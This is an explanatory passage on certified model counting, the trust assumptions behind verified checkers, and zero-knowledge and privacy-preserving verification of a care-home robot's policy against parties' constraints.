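Certifying a count is harder than certifying that there is no solution, because the certificate must show that the counter neither missed a solution nor counted one twice. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) first convert the formula into a graph that makes counting easy. In this graph, "or" joins only alternatives that cannot both be true, and "and" joins only parts that share no variables. The verifier can then add probabilities at each "or" and multiply them at each "and".

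Take the clauses x1 ∨ x2 ∨ x3 and x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5 from the earlier example with fair coins. Separating the cases where x3 is true and false gives

x3 ∨ (¬x3 ∧ (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x4 ∨ x5))

The first case has probability 1/2 and the second has probability 1/2 · 3/4 · 3/4 = 9/32. Their sum is 25/32, the same result as before.

An existing program called D4 builds the graph, another program writes a proof that the graph is equivalent to the original formula, and a checker confirms the proof. The user only has to trust the checker and the program that evaluates the graph. Bryant and colleagues verified a version of both in the theorem prover Lean.

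They tested the method on 180 problems from counting competitions. D4 finished 123 of these within 4,000 seconds, and the team fully certified 111 of them. With a fast checker that the team had not verified, certification took a median of 12.5 times as long as D4 itself. Some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes. On a smaller set of problems, the verified checker usually took about 3.5 times as long as the fast one. Bryant and colleagues report that they had run D4 thousands of times without finding an incorrect result. An insurer might therefore decide to certify a count only if an error would be very expensive.

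For seven other problems, they proved only that every solution of the graph is a solution of the formula. The graph may miss some solutions, so the count is a lower bound. That is enough for the insurer if the formula describes runs without a collision, because the probability of such a run is at least the certified figure. If the formula describes collisions, a lower bound can't show that the policy meets the limit.

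### What a party still has to trust

A valid certificate depends on the world model, the formal reading of the party's constraint, and the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to cover a set of world models, so the nurse could reduce her dependence on a single model by asking for a second one in which corridors are more often blocked. The policy would then need a valid certificate in each. She also has to confirm that the checker has read her constraint correctly, for example with a deadline of 5 steps rather than 50. Bryant and colleagues' verified checker helps because it can print the formula it has read for the user to compare with the original file.

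Even a verified checker relies on unverified software. This one depends on Lean, on the translation of the checker into an executable program, and on fast routines for arithmetic and arrays. Trusting these is still less risky than trusting a large solver.

Without a formal proof, a mistake in a checker is easy to overlook. Bryant and colleagues found one in an earlier method for certifying counts, which allowed a proof step that can remove some solutions but never all of them. Such a step is safe when checking whether any solution exists, but it can change the count. For example, the formula x1 ∨ x3 has 6 solutions over three variables, and the step can add the clause x2 ∨ ¬x3, which leaves only 4. A faulty program could therefore have obtained a certificate for the wrong count. In the care home, such a step would be safe for the resident, who asks whether a violation is possible, but not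 for the insurer, who asks how likely one is.

### Guarantees that need a joint certificate

The owner cannot always combine the parties' separate certificates into a joint guarantee. A joint probability limit needs its own certificate unless the union bound already proves it.

A certificate of equal treatment cannot be split into a separate one for each resident, because it has to compare the policy's runs for different residents. Anyone who checks it may learn facts about those residents, including who can pay, so the regulator may be the only party allowed to see it.

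### Keeping the policy or a constraint private

A constraint can be private as well. If a resident demands that the robot never mention her medication in front of visitors, other parties who read the constraint learn that she takes medication. If she has access to the closed system, she can check the constraint on her own computer without cryptography. Verification is harder if the manufacturer keeps the policy secret, or if other parties want evidence that the policy satisfies her undisclosed constraint.

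Zero-knowledge proofs could help because they let a prover convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Usually the prover first publishes a commitment, which hides its contents and prevents the prover from changing them later. However, most of the tested methods hide the system or the proof and leave the constraint public.

Berrang and colleagues hide the system's initial states and steps. If all four parties' proofs refer to the same commitment, they concern the same hidden system, which also meets the first condition for joining verdicts. They tested two methods with a limit of two hours:

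| Model of a network protocol | Method based on a list of states | Method based on linear rules |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,600 states | 31 minutes to list states and steps, 3 minutes of setup, 1 minute to prove, 38 seconds to check | 25 minutes to prove, 3 minutes to check |
| About 8,800 states | Over 2 hours to list states and steps | 32 minutes to prove, 3 minutes to check |
| About 2 million states | Not attempted | 25 minutes to prove, 3 minutes to check |

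The amount of computation the second method needs depends on the number of conditions to prove, not on the number of states. It ran out of memory on a scheduling program with only about 1,200 states but 38,427 conditions. The care home's 10,000 states are probably too many for the prototype of the first method. The second method works only if someone can write the system as linear rules, which would be difficult for a large neural policy.

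The ranking function is public in both methods, so it can reveal something about the system. Likewise, the nurse's certificate, a table of remaining steps, could reveal the robot's speed and the distances between rooms. Berrang and colleagues leave users to choose certificates that reveal little, and regard a systematic method for this as an open problem.

Karthikeyan and colleagues hide only the proof. An earlier protocol, ZKUNSAT, splits each chain of resolution steps into single steps and needs memory for every intermediate clause. Their method gives all chains the same length, so the lengths reveal nothing. With 32 gigabytes of memory and chains of 16 steps, it certified 357 of 510 formulas, while ZKUNSAT certified 220. The formulas come from a 2002 competition because newer ones tend to have much longer proofs.

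Hiding the formula too creates an opportunity for fraud. Shen and colleagues note that a dishonest prover could add "x" and "not x" to a secret formula. The formula would then have no solution, but this would prove nothing about the system. They therefore keep the constraint public and hide only the system. The prover must show that the hidden part has a solution by itself and shares only the agreed inputs and outputs with the public part, so any contradiction must come from a conflict between the two. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) describes ZKUNSAT as working with a private formula, but Shen's and Karthikeyan's teams both treat that formula as public.

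The same idea might work with the roles reversed, with the system public and the resident's constraint hidden. The hidden formula would describe violations of the constraint, and the prover would show that the formula has a solution, which rules out constraints that nothing could violate. Shen and colleagues tested only hidden circuits, so the cost for hidden constraints is unknown. For circuits that multiply 4-bit and 5-bit numbers, their method took 20 and 160 seconds, about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary solver. A component of the AES encryption standard took 83 minutes, or 29 with a shortcut that reveals more about the proof's structure.

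Other protocols do hide the constraint, but they monitor a running system instead of proving anything in advance. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) presents two protocols. In one of them, the monitor learns only whether the system satisfies the constraint, and the system learns nothing about the constraint. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) compares a secret run with a secret temporal formula. Both sides learn how clearly the run satisfies or violates the formula, and how long the other's input is. The protocol assumes that both sides follow its rules. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) divides the monitor among several parties, at least one of which must be honest. With such a protocol, the resident would not have to tell the manufacturer what she was checking for, but she would find out that the robot had mentioned her medication only after it happened.
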